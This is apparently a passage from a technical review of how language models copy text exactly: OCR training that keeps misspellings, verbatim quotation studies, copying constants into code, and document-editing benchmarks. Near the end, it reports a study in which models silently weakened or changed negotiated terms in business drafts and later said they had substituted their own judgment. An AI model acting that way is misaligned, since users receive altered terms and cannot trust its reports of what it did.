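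The teacher also made more mistakes as training went on, on tokens that the student already had right. Its first choice was wrong for 9.5% of these tokens at step 100 and 42.9% at step 300. This is surprising, because the teacher is given the text and only has to copy it.

Part of the explanation is probably that the student learned to spell altered words out in small pieces. Before training, it used an average of 1.2 tokens for each altered word, often because it wrote the ordinary word as a single token. After training, it used 3.8. In one example, the page has "wcrsen" instead of "worsen". After writing "w", the student gave "c" a probability of 79%, while the teacher gave it about 0.001%.

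The teacher may sometimes have given a correct token a low probability because it favored a longer piece of the same word. At step 300, the teacher gave about 10,300 correct tokens a much lower probability than the student did. The teacher's top prediction also fit the printed text in 43% of these cases but not in 56%, so most of the disagreements were real errors by the teacher. Training the teacher on text split into similarly small pieces might keep it useful for longer, though the study didn't test this.

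### What the training achieved

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-2B. GlitchText, the set of familiar passages from Yao and colleagues, has separate scores for how often a model preserves a deliberate error and how often it restores the original. The remaining cases are omissions and other misreadings. All figures are percentages except the OmniDocBench score, which is out of 100.

| Training | CHAOS-Bench, preserved | GlitchText, preserved | GlitchText, corrected | OmniDocBench |
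|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 76.5 | 14.9 | 80.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 82.2 | 10.7 | 90.3 |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 | 90.8 |
| GRPO with a constant teacher | 55.5 | 91.3 | 3.1 | 90.9 |
| GAD-RL | 59.9 | 93.4 | 3.4 | 91.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest improvement on CHAOS-Bench, raising recall by 34 points. GRPO scored 14 points higher than supervised fine-tuning, and the full GAD-RL method scored 8 points higher than GRPO. So a developer without the computing power for reinforcement learning could still gain a lot from supervised fine-tuning on altered pages.

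GRPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning may also be somewhat smaller than reported, because Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate, one millionth, for every method. DeepSeekMath also used this rate for reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning often works better with a higher one. GRPO also requires much more computation, because the model has to write eight transcripts of every page.

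Ordinary document reading didn't suffer. Between supervised fine-tuning and GAD-RL, the score on OmniDocBench rose by 0.9 points, while recall on CHAOS-Bench, which tests exact copying, rose by 22 points. A developer who looked only at OmniDocBench would see little reason to continue training.

The teacher's benefit is less certain than GRPO's. On a second model, Qwen3-VL-2B, GAD-RL preserved 56.4% of the altered words on CHAOS-Bench, compared with 52.6% for GRPO. The gain is only 3.8 points, and the study appears to have trained each version once, so luck could account for some of it. A teacher with constant influence lowered this model's recall to 41.7%, well below GRPO alone. On Qwen3.5-2B, such a teacher helped at only one of the four strengths the researchers tried.

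Further tests on Qwen3.5-2B show which parts of GAD-RL mattered:

- Without attenuation, recall fell from 59.9% to 54.1%.
- With an untrained copy of the model as the teacher, it was 54.4%.
- Without the lower weight on tokens that the student finds unlikely, it was 56.0%.
- Without the gate, it was 59.3%. CHAOS-Bench has 500 pages with two or three altered words each, so this difference is only six to nine words and could easily be chance.

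A simpler schedule, which reduced the teacher's influence steadily over the 300 steps, reached 56.9%. Applying the teacher only to transcripts with a reward below 0.5 reached 57.7%. Either might be good enough for someone who doesn't want to implement the full method.

The study doesn't compare the blended reward with edit similarity alone, so it isn't clear how much of GRPO's improvement came from the blend. The calculation above does give a good reason to expect the blend to work better.

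It also isn't clear whether the trained models add misspellings of their own. The recall half of the reward ignores ordinary words, and one wrong letter on a page of 3,500 characters lowers the blended reward by only about 0.0001. A model trained to reproduce misspellings could therefore write one where the page has none. The OmniDocBench scores don't show this happening, but they also cover tables, formulas and other features. Running the trained model on unaltered copies of the CHAOS-Bench pages would be a better check.

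### Why one test gives 98% and another 51%

After training with GRPO alone, Qwen3.5-2B preserved 98.1% of the altered words on Wang and colleagues' 1,000 test pages but only 51.5% on CHAOS-Bench. Both test sets consist of academic text with single letters changed. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their appendices suggest possible causes.

The two tests match words differently. On the researchers' own pages, a program removes formatting marks and spaces from the transcript, converts it to a standard form of Unicode and aligns it with the reference. An altered word counts if it matches at the right place. CHAOS-Bench instead searches the whole transcript for the altered word, ignoring case, and accepts only whole-word matches. This search could miss "robusfness" if a model splits it with a hyphen or puts a formatting mark in the middle, but models probably don't do this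 often enough to explain a 47-point difference. CHAOS-Bench is also more lenient about position, because the word can appear anywhere.

A more likely cause is that the researchers' test pages closely resemble the training pages, because the same program made both. It took text from papers' source files, arranged it in academic layouts and chose the substitute letters from the same table. The student never saw the test pages themselves, but by the end of training it had seen 5,760 altered pages of the same kind. Li and colleagues made the CHAOS-Bench pages separately, so their layouts and letter substitutions may be less familiar to the student.

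Legibility could also matter. If the text on the CHAOS-Bench pages is smaller or denser, the model gets less image detail for each letter and may guess more, as DeepSeek-OCR did in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B preserved 7% of the altered words on the researchers' pages and 4% on CHAOS-Bench, but these scores can't show whether legibility matters, because a model that restores almost every altered word will score near zero however clear the print is.

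If a traditional OCR program preserved nearly all the altered words on CHAOS-Bench, that would show that the letters are legible and that most of the trained models' remaining errors are probably rewriting. However, Li and colleagues' published comparison includes only vision-language models. CHAOS-Bench also doesn't record what a model wrote instead of the altered word, so its score doesn't distinguish corrections from misreadings and omissions.

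GlitchText is much easier than CHAOS-Bench, perhaps because its passages appear on a plain background. The untrained model preserved 76% of the errors in GlitchText but lost 96% of the altered words on the CHAOS-Bench pages, so testing it only on GlitchText could overstate how well it copies.

The two published sets of CHAOS-Bench scores use slightly different averages. Li and colleagues calculate recall for each page and average the pages, while Wang and colleagues count all the words together. This should make little difference because every page has two or three altered words, so the 14% for HunyuanOCR-1.5 can reasonably be compared with the 60% for GAD-RL, although GAD-RL's model was trained on the same kind of alteration.

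Other kinds of text will need their own training pages and tests. Training on Wang and colleagues' altered pages teaches a model to keep a wrong letter that turns a word into nonsense. The model might still change "theirselves" to "themselves" or modernize an old spelling, because those forms look different from a random typo. An archive training a model to transcribe its letters could include dialect, old spellings and grammatical errors in the altered pages. It could leave one of these categories out of training and test the model on it, to see whether the model had learned to copy exactly or only to recognize the kinds of variation it was trained on.

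## Quoting sources word for word

A model can quote from a document in the prompt or from memory. If the document is in the prompt, the model can copy the exact words, and a program can check the quotation by searching the document for it. A quotation from memory has to come from the model's weights, and the prompt contains no source text to check it against.

The typical errors differ too. When a model quotes from a document, its language prior can replace a word in the text, as when "responsible" became "responsive" in the FullCite example. When it quotes from memory, it has only what it learned in training, which may favor a common misquotation over the original. Many people misquote a line from the film *Casablanca* as "Play it again, Sam", so that version may have appeared more often in the model's training data than the real one, "Play it, Sam". A model quoting from memory can also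 merge two passages or credit real words to the wrong source, as with the Broussard quotation in Rosenbaum's book.

### How 14 models quoted clinical guidelines

The most detailed test of quoting from a document is a clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, published in September 2026. They tested 14 models on 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from 74 subsections of the guidelines, so the guidelines nearly always contained the answers. Some questions were about facts, some were about patient cases, and some were about how to discuss a treatment with a patient.

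DeepSeek V4 Flash picked the relevant sections for each question, and every model received the same ones. The models had to answer in two or three short sentences and put a short verbatim quotation after each claim. The evaluation then had four stages:

1. **Find the claims.** A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. **Look for a citation.** A claim passes if a citation follows it before the next claim.
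3. **Check the wording.** A program searches the cited section for the quotation. It accepts ellipses and small differences in case or symbols.
4. **Judge the support.** DeepSeek V4 Flash sees only the question, the claim and its verbatim quotations, and decides whether they support every point of the claim.

The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed each stage. The last column also includes claims whose missing evidence was found in a new search of the same sections.

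| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported after new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
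| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Eleven of the 14 models attached a verbatim quotation to more than 90% of their claims. All of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 quotations passed the wording check, and 99.5% matched the guideline character for character. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed, and 45% were exact.

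The three weakest models also had trouble with the format. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. If each citation could cover up to five claims, the share of the model's claims that have a citation would rise from 50% to 86%. But a third of its quotations also failed the wording check, so the format explains only part of its low score.

Copying a sentence or two from a clean document now seems close to solved for the stronger models. But the study doesn't show whether they would also preserve an error in the source, because clinical guidelines are carefully edited and each model could choose which passages to quote.

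### Exact quotations that don't support the claim

The largest losses came at the last stage. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supports the dose and the purpose but doesn't include the 12th week. Opus 5 provided quotations for 401 claims that they didn't fully support. Of these claims, 347 added details that weren't in the quotation, as this one did, and another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than it was.

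Among claims with a verbatim quotation, the quotations fully supported 38% of Opus 5's and 77% of GPT-5.4's. Opus 5's longer claims, which contain more points to support, explain only a small part of this gap. About half of its claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written short, medium and long claims in the same proportions as GPT-5.4, the quotations would have fully supported about 45% of its claims.

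Most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had received. DeepSeek V4 Flash searched those sections for a passage that stated the unsupported part of each claim, and a program confirmed that the passage was verbatim. This raised Opus 5's share from 37.1% to 85.1%. The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because DeepSeek also judged whether the passages it proposed filled the gaps. Still, a second search like this would be easy to add to a real system.

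The original instructions may have caused part of the problem by asking for a "SHORT" quotation. When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting every point of the claim, Opus 5's share rose to 54.0% and GPT-5 mini's to 88.6%. The quotations were about 27% longer on average, and nearly as many were verbatim as before.

The 37.1% also comes from a single run. Two repeats with the original instructions gave 43.4% and 43.2%. The judge was rather strict, too. Two of the researchers labeled 70 cases by hand. They agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of them and were more lenient whenever they disagreed. Of the 30 claims that the judge had labeled partially supported, they accepted four and five, respectively. If they had accepted a similar share of Opus 5's partially supported claims, its score in the first run would have been around 45%, which would still leave more than half of its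 claims without full support.

### When the wording is wrong

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, August 2026) gives more detail about how quotations differ from their sources. The study gave six models 67 questions adapted from a question-answering service for vets, along with up to ten research articles per question. The models had to support each claim with at least one excerpt and name the source and line numbers.

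A program first searched for each excerpt on the cited lines. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the unmatched excerpts into three groups: those that differed only in formatting, faithful paraphrases, and those with fabricated text. The second column of figures includes the first and also counts excerpts with formatting differences, ellipses or wrong line numbers.

| Model | Exact match | Same wording | Paraphrase | Fabrication |
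|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 96.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 93.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 96.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 91.0% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 62.1% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 were about equally good at preserving the wording. GPT-5.4 looks much worse in the exact-match column only because it used more ellipses, which are legitimate in a quotation.

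Paraphrases were more common than fabrications for every model. They're also harder for readers to notice, because the meaning is right even though the words in quotation marks aren't the source's. The small percentages are approximate, since the classifier agreed with human labels on only 89 of 100 excerpts.

A low error rate can still affect most answers if each answer contains many quotations. Opus 4.6 gave about 30 per answer, and 3.4% of them were paraphrased or fabricated, so the average answer had about one false quotation. Opus 5 gave only about five per answer in the clinical study. This might be one reason it did better there, along with being a newer model and having cleaner source text.

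The veterinary study's scoring method, VetScore, also helps decide which unsupported claims matter most. It splits an answer into claims, checks each one against the excerpts, and rates from 1 to 5 how much harm it could do if it were wrong. A claim at level 5, such as a drug dose, counts about 50 times as much as a claim at level 1, such as the year of a study. With the best judge model, the support scores correlated at 0.78 with those of veterinary experts.

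### GopherCite and the choice of quotations

Training a model to support its answers with verbatim quotations goes back to GopherCite, which DeepMind presented in March 2022 in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). GopherCite used constrained decoding to make sure that each quotation was in the source, and people judged whether the quotation supported the answer.

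"Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes" describes training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to write a claim, the document's title and the quotation in a special notation. After only 60 training steps on good examples, about 75% of its quotations were verbatim even without constrained decoding.

Choosing a good quotation was harder, so the researchers collected 33,242 human ratings of paired answers and trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. GopherCite could then write 64 answers to a question and return the one with the highest predicted score. On a set of factual questions, this raised the share of answers that people found both plausible and supported from 50% to 80%. On questions that needed an explanation, a version that also used reinforcement learning reached 67%. When the system declined to answer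 the 30% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, the two figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

As in the clinical study, exact wording was not the main obstacle. An untrained version of Gopher used only constrained decoding, which guaranteed verbatim quotations, but people found just 21% of its answers to the explanation questions plausible and supported. The figure was 42% when a program instead chose the passages most similar to the answer.

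Like the models in the clinical study, GopherCite wrote its claim first and then looked for a quotation to support it. This order makes it easy to write a claim that no short passage supports. Kartáč and colleagues mention an earlier method that extracts the quotations first and writes the answer from them, which should make unsupported additions less likely.

A claim can be false even when a quotation supports it. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. People rated 59% of its answers to trick questions like this as plausible and supported, but only 22% as truthful and informative. An exact quotation can also be one-sided, for instance if it comes from a study that others failed to replicate. Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI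 researcher.

### How preference optimization works

Later researchers trained models on preferences without a separate reward model. The usual method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P_ref(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))])

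Here P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and P_ref is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred response twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.51 with β = 0.3. With a smaller β, the probabilities have to change more for the same reduction, which lets the model move further from where it started.

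Judging by the formula, a good way to train exact quotation is to use pairs of responses that are identical up to one changed word. A program could easily make such pairs by altering one word in a correct quotation. A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so if the preferred response has "responsible" where the rejected one has "responsive", the terms for everything before that word cancel out. The training signal then comes only from the changed word and what follows. In GRPO, by contrast, a single silent correction affects every token in the transcript equally.

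However, the DPO loss depends only on the difference in likelihood between the two responses, so it can fall even if the exact quotation becomes less likely, as long as the altered one's likelihood drops more. Developers should therefore measure how often the trained model quotes correctly instead of relying on the loss.

### Quote-Tuning: more overlap with Wikipedia

The best-known attempt to improve quoting from memory is Quote-Tuning. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, wanted models to reuse sentences from reliable texts that they had seen in training, so that readers would have less to check. The method has four steps:

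1. **Sample.** The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google. It doesn't receive any documents.
2. **Score.** A program takes every string of 25 consecutive characters in an answer and checks whether it appears in a copy of Wikipedia. The share that does is called the QUIP-Score.
3. **Make pairs.** For each question, the program pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. If several pairs qualify, it uses the one with the highest average score. If none does, it drops the question.
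4. **Optimize.** DPO trains the model to prefer the answer with the higher score.

No one has to label anything, and the preferred answers are the model's own, so they already fit the question. The table shows the average QUIP-Score, in percent. The first two rows are for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the third is for the base version. "Best of 32" means sampling 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

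| Task | Original model | Best of 32 | Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | 34.9 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Explanation questions from Reddit | 26.8 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
| Continuing a Wikipedia article | 25.7 | 47.9 | 59.2 |

Prompting the model to use only information from Wikipedia raised the score on the first task only slightly, from 34.9 to 36.2. Supervised fine-tuning on real Wikipedia text also helped very little with continuing articles, where it scored only 29.1. The method also worked on three other models from 2024, with gains of 10 to 15 points.

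On a set of trick questions, the tuned model also gave more answers that were both truthful and informative (51.5% compared with 46.6%). Its scores on four general tests fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

But the QUIP-Score measures overlap, which is much weaker than correct quotation. Twenty-five characters are only about five words, and the trained model's output doesn't show which words are copied or where they come from. A false sentence can also score well. According to Wikipedia, the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar "won the award a record six times", meaning the league's most valuable player award. The sentence "LeBron James won the award a record six times." is false, since James won it four times, but at least 10 of its 22 strings of 25 characters appear in Wikipedia. Its score is therefore at least 45%, which is higher than the original model's average.

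Quote-Tuning showed that preference optimization can make a model reproduce much more memorized wording, but it didn't test whether a model could reproduce a particular quotation correctly on request. A better test would be to prompt a model for specific passages from known works and compare each answer with the original. The results are also old, and a current model that can search the web has less need to quote from memory.

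### Copy-Paste: trusting the document

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, applied preference optimization to documents in the prompt. They had noticed that models that copied more from a document tended to invent less, and trained models to build their answers from copied passages. To produce suitable answers, they used three kinds of prompt:

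- **CP-Order** extracts relevant sentences from the document and puts them in a sensible order.
- **CP-Link** does the same but lets the model add linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- **CP-Refine** has one model write an answer and another suggest how to copy more, for up to five rounds.

For each question, the researchers also generated three ordinary responses. They filtered all six responses for faithfulness, amount of copying, relevance and fluency, then had a language model compare the remaining ones in pairs to choose the best. If the correct answer was known, they appended it to the best response and wrong answers to the other copied responses. This gave about five training pairs per question, and DPO needed only 365 questions.

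The main test gave models passages containing deliberately false information and asked them to answer according to the passage. Llama-3-8B chose the right option 92.8% of the time after Copy-Paste training on 365 questions, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method, which used 18,000 examples. However, 241 of the 365 questions came from the same dataset as the test. On another dataset, Copy-Paste led by only 5 to 9 points among methods that hadn't trained on it.

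Copying may not have caused most of the improvement. When the researchers did not add right and wrong answers, accuracy fell almost to the untrained model's level. Training on ordinary answers without the copied ones also gave worse results than the full method, so both parts seem to matter.

These are also multiple-choice tests, which show whether a model's answers follow the document but not whether it quotes the document exactly. Someone who needs accurate quotations would still have to check them. The method also helps less when the document isn't clear. Training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75% to 87% on medical questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, but only from 49% to 51% where they had at first disagreed.

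### Does rewarding overlap lead to padding?

A model rewarded for copying could pad its answers with copied text or quote irrelevant passages. Quote-Tuning shows little sign of padding, since answers averaged 116 tokens before training and 118 after. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rule that paired answers must have similar lengths, the tuned model's answers got shorter, at 106 tokens.

This makes sense because the QUIP-Score is a share, so extra length alone doesn't raise it. But replacing useful text with irrelevant copied text would, so the researchers compared the answers with reference answers. The overlap in wording rose slightly on questions like those in training and fell slightly on the Reddit questions, so the answers probably didn't become much less relevant.

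Long and colleagues tested a rival decoding method, CoCoLex, on the passages with false information. A typical response was 98.9% copied from the document, but only 17.9% of responses contained the expected answer. Copy-Paste copied less, 84.4% of a typical response, but 37.2% of its responses contained the expected answer. A third method reached 100% copying in a typical response by writing just four tokens. A reward for overlap alone would have scored CoCoLex and this third method above Copy-Paste.

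The measure of overlap matters too. A model could earn a high score by copying many short phrases and connecting them in its own way, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the QUIP-Score. Long and colleagues use two measures:

- Copy coverage = copied tokens / all tokens in the answer
- Copy density = sum of the squared lengths of the copied fragments / all tokens in the answer

Suppose 80 tokens of a 100-token answer come from the document. Coverage is 0.8 however they are arranged, but density is 1.6 if they form 40 fragments of two tokens each and 16 if they form four fragments of 20. Density is therefore higher for real quotations than for scattered phrases. It is also high when a model copies the whole document. CoCoLex had a density of 50, compared with 10 for Copy-Paste.

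Strict copying can also make answers read badly. With one small model, answers made only of reordered sentences were much less fluent than ordinary ones, by a standard measure of how predictable the text is. CP-Refine's versions were about as fluent as ordinary ones.

The objection is valid for rewards based only on overlap. A safer reward would first require each quotation to match its source exactly, then give credit for how well the quotation supports the claim, with no extra credit for quoting more. GopherCite came close to this in 2022. A developer could now use a language model for much of the judging, provided that people check a sample of its decisions.

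### Quotations and copyright

Some developers train their models not to reproduce long copyrighted passages, or filter out responses that do. These measures could also block legitimate quotation. A filter that matches the words of a response against a protected book can't distinguish a quotation in a review from an attempt to obtain a whole chapter. Blocking only matches above a set length helps, but it would still stop a lawyer or scholar who needs to quote a long passage in full.

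A model trained to paraphrase protected text could end up doing so even inside quotation marks, which would be worse than blocking the response because it is harder to notice. This is plausible, but neither the clinical study nor the veterinary one tested it, and both used guidelines or articles that the models were free to quote.

Zhang and colleagues warn that Quote-Tuning could lead a model to reproduce copyrighted or private text if the texts it is rewarded for quoting are not chosen carefully. They avoid this problem by rewarding overlap only with Wikipedia, so the method does not help someone who wants an exact quotation from a recent novel.

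A direct test could use pairs of passages, one in the public domain and one under copyright, and ask models to quote each one both from memory and from a document in the prompt. The passages in each pair would have to be about equally well known, since models remember text better if they have seen it often. If a model quoted the copyrighted passage less accurately even with the text in the prompt, poor memory couldn't be the reason, and the copyright measures would be a likely cause.

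Until someone runs such a test, the safest way to quote a copyrighted work is the line-number method described earlier, because the model never has to reproduce the words.

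## Copying data and editing documents without altering the rest

When a model copies a price list into a program, it has to copy every value exactly, and when it changes one clause of a contract, it has to leave the others unchanged. A program can easily check both requirements, but people more often check only that the code runs or that the new clause reads well.

### Hundreds of constants in a program

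In January 2026, Haque and colleagues tested how well 11 open models copy numbers into code. They gave each model a list of 100, 300 or 500 numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and asked for Python code containing them. In one prompt, they told the model to assign each number to its own variable and return nothing else. In the other, they asked for code that adds up the numbers, and they banned lists and similar structures so that the model still had to write each number as a separate constant. They ran each model 100 times with each prompt and list length.

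A program then searched the code for each number as an exact string, so a rounded number counted as missing. A run counted as perfect only if the code contained every number. The table shows the average share of numbers copied.

| Model | 100 numbers | 300 numbers | 500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 73.9% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.9% | 52.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 23.2% | 1.5% |
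| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.4% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 36.4% | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| All 11 models | 63.5% | 15.7% | 7.1% |

About 41% of the runs with 100 numbers were perfect, but none of the 4,400 longer runs were. Small, independent errors can't explain this drop. If Llama 3.3 had kept copying 99.67% of numbers correctly, it would have copied about 37% of the 300-number lists perfectly.

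The longer runs failed in two ways. Some models copied a large part of the list and then stopped, and the best run with 500 numbers contained 271 of them. Other outputs looked like code but contained none of the numbers. This happened in 45% of runs with 300 numbers and 57% of runs with 500. With 300 numbers, gpt-oss-20b failed in both ways, typically copying 214 but copying none in a quarter of its runs.

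Haque and colleagues think the models lose track of which numbers they have already written. A length limit could also explain much of the result. A list of 500 such numbers takes at least 6,000 tokens, and the code needs at least as many, so the software running the models may have cut off the prompt or the answer. The researchers didn't analyze the raw outputs, so they can't rule this out. They also tested no frontier models, so the study doesn't show how many numbers a current model can copy when the length limit is high enough.

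The scoring can't detect extra numbers, duplicates or a changed order, all of which could matter in a real program.

### Why a wrong digit escapes notice

A program with a wrong digit usually still runs, like the module with missing sensor values. The mistake is also hard to see because the surrounding digits give no hint of the correct one, whereas the words around a mistake in a sentence can reveal it. Haque and colleagues point out that people reviewing code tend to look at its logic and rarely check hundreds of numbers.

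Even a test that compares the program's result with the correct total can miss the error, because Python's standard floating-point numbers keep only about 16 significant digits and these constants have 28. A mistake in the last ten decimal places would therefore almost never change the sum. The mistake would still matter if another program later used the same digits as an exact decimal or an identifier.

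Errors in more significant digits can also look reasonable. In a test task from *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026), a workbook gives California's electricity total for one month as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. Two digits are swapped, and the total is off by only 3%.

The safest solution is to keep the values in a separate data file and have the model write only the code that loads it. If the values have to be in the code, the program can count them and calculate a *checksum*, a short value that changes if any character changes. Another program should calculate the expected checksum from the original list, since a model might get the checksum wrong as well.

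Models also sometimes change a value because they disagree with it. In *I Know Better Than You* (December 2026), AlShikh gave 15 models 145 business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instructions without saying so in 43% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, and the other 13 models in 6% on average. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude changes, the model replied in 75% of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but the user gets the wrong term whatever the cause. Comparing the draft with a list of the agreed terms would catch both deliberate changes and slips.

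### Notes that replace the original

A value can change before the model starts to copy it. Many assistants save space in long conversations by storing summaries or extracted facts in place of the original messages. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks for type hints "everywhere". A summary might record only that the user prefers type hints, which loses the requirement to use them everywhere.

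To measure the effect, An built a question-answering system and varied only what it stored. One version stored 512-character pieces of the conversation word for word, while the other stored facts, decisions and events that GPT-4o mini extracted from it. In both, GPT-4o answered questions using the stored items that seemed most relevant.

The verbatim version answered 43.9% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, compared with 28.0% for the extracted version. On LongMemEval-S, which has longer histories, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. Storing the extracted facts alongside the original text gave about the same scores as storing the text alone, so the extracted version's lower scores came from discarding the original.

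In a further test that stored single sentences verbatim, the size of the stored pieces explained 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap, which leaves about 60% for lost or altered wording. Extraction did better on artificial conversations in which each planted fact fitted one of the extractor's categories and the questions combined several facts. The verbatim version was also worse at recognizing questions it couldn't answer.

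The judge for these scores accepted paraphrases as correct. In a separate test that required the exact wording, the gap was much larger, with 91% for verbatim text and 14% for summaries. An assistant that has to reuse a price or a clause from earlier in a conversation should therefore look it up in the original message.

### DELEGATE-52

The best-known test of whether models leave the rest of a document unchanged when they edit it is DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft researchers published in April 2026. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used it to test 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each of the 310 test cases has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the model doesn't need.

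Checking so many different edits by hand would take a lot of expert work, so the researchers used edits that a model can reverse:

1. The model receives a document and an instruction, such as splitting an organization's ledger into one file for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the same model receives the result and the opposite instruction, here to merge the files back into one ledger in date order.
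3. A program compares the final document with the original. A perfect model would have restored it.
4. The next pair of instructions starts from the restored document, including any damage. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions.

The comparison depends on the field. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't. The score measures whether the content is preserved, so a document with a perfect score could still have different wording.

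The table shows the scores of six of the models, out of 100. The last column shows how many test runs included a severe failure, which is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
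| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

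Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4 finished with 91 points on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8, so giving a model only the document it has to edit is an easy way to improve its results.

Most of the tasks behind the 25% figure involve reorganizing or converting a whole document, which Laban and colleagues found causes more damage than local changes. The figure therefore doesn't estimate the damage from a smaller request, such as adding a paragraph to a report. In May, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test and argued that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of how much such checks help.

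### A few bad edits, not steady wear

A steady loss of 1.4% per interaction would produce the same total, because 0.986 to the 20th power is about 0.75. Each edit would then do a little damage, and examining one closely would give a fair idea of the others.

But a few severe failures caused about 80% of the total loss, while many other round trips restored the document almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19 points on average, and severe failures caused 86% of that. Only 38% of its runs had such a failure, so each affected run lost roughly 43 points this way. Smaller errors together accounted for less than 3 points per run.

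This makes occasional checks misleading. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a severe failure in the first round trip, so someone who tried it once would probably see nothing seriously wrong and might stop checking. A program should compare the document before and after every edit and save each version, so the user can return to the last good one.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors. Counting the entries in a ledger would reveal a deletion, but finding a changed amount would require comparing the entries with the originals.

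### Newer systems

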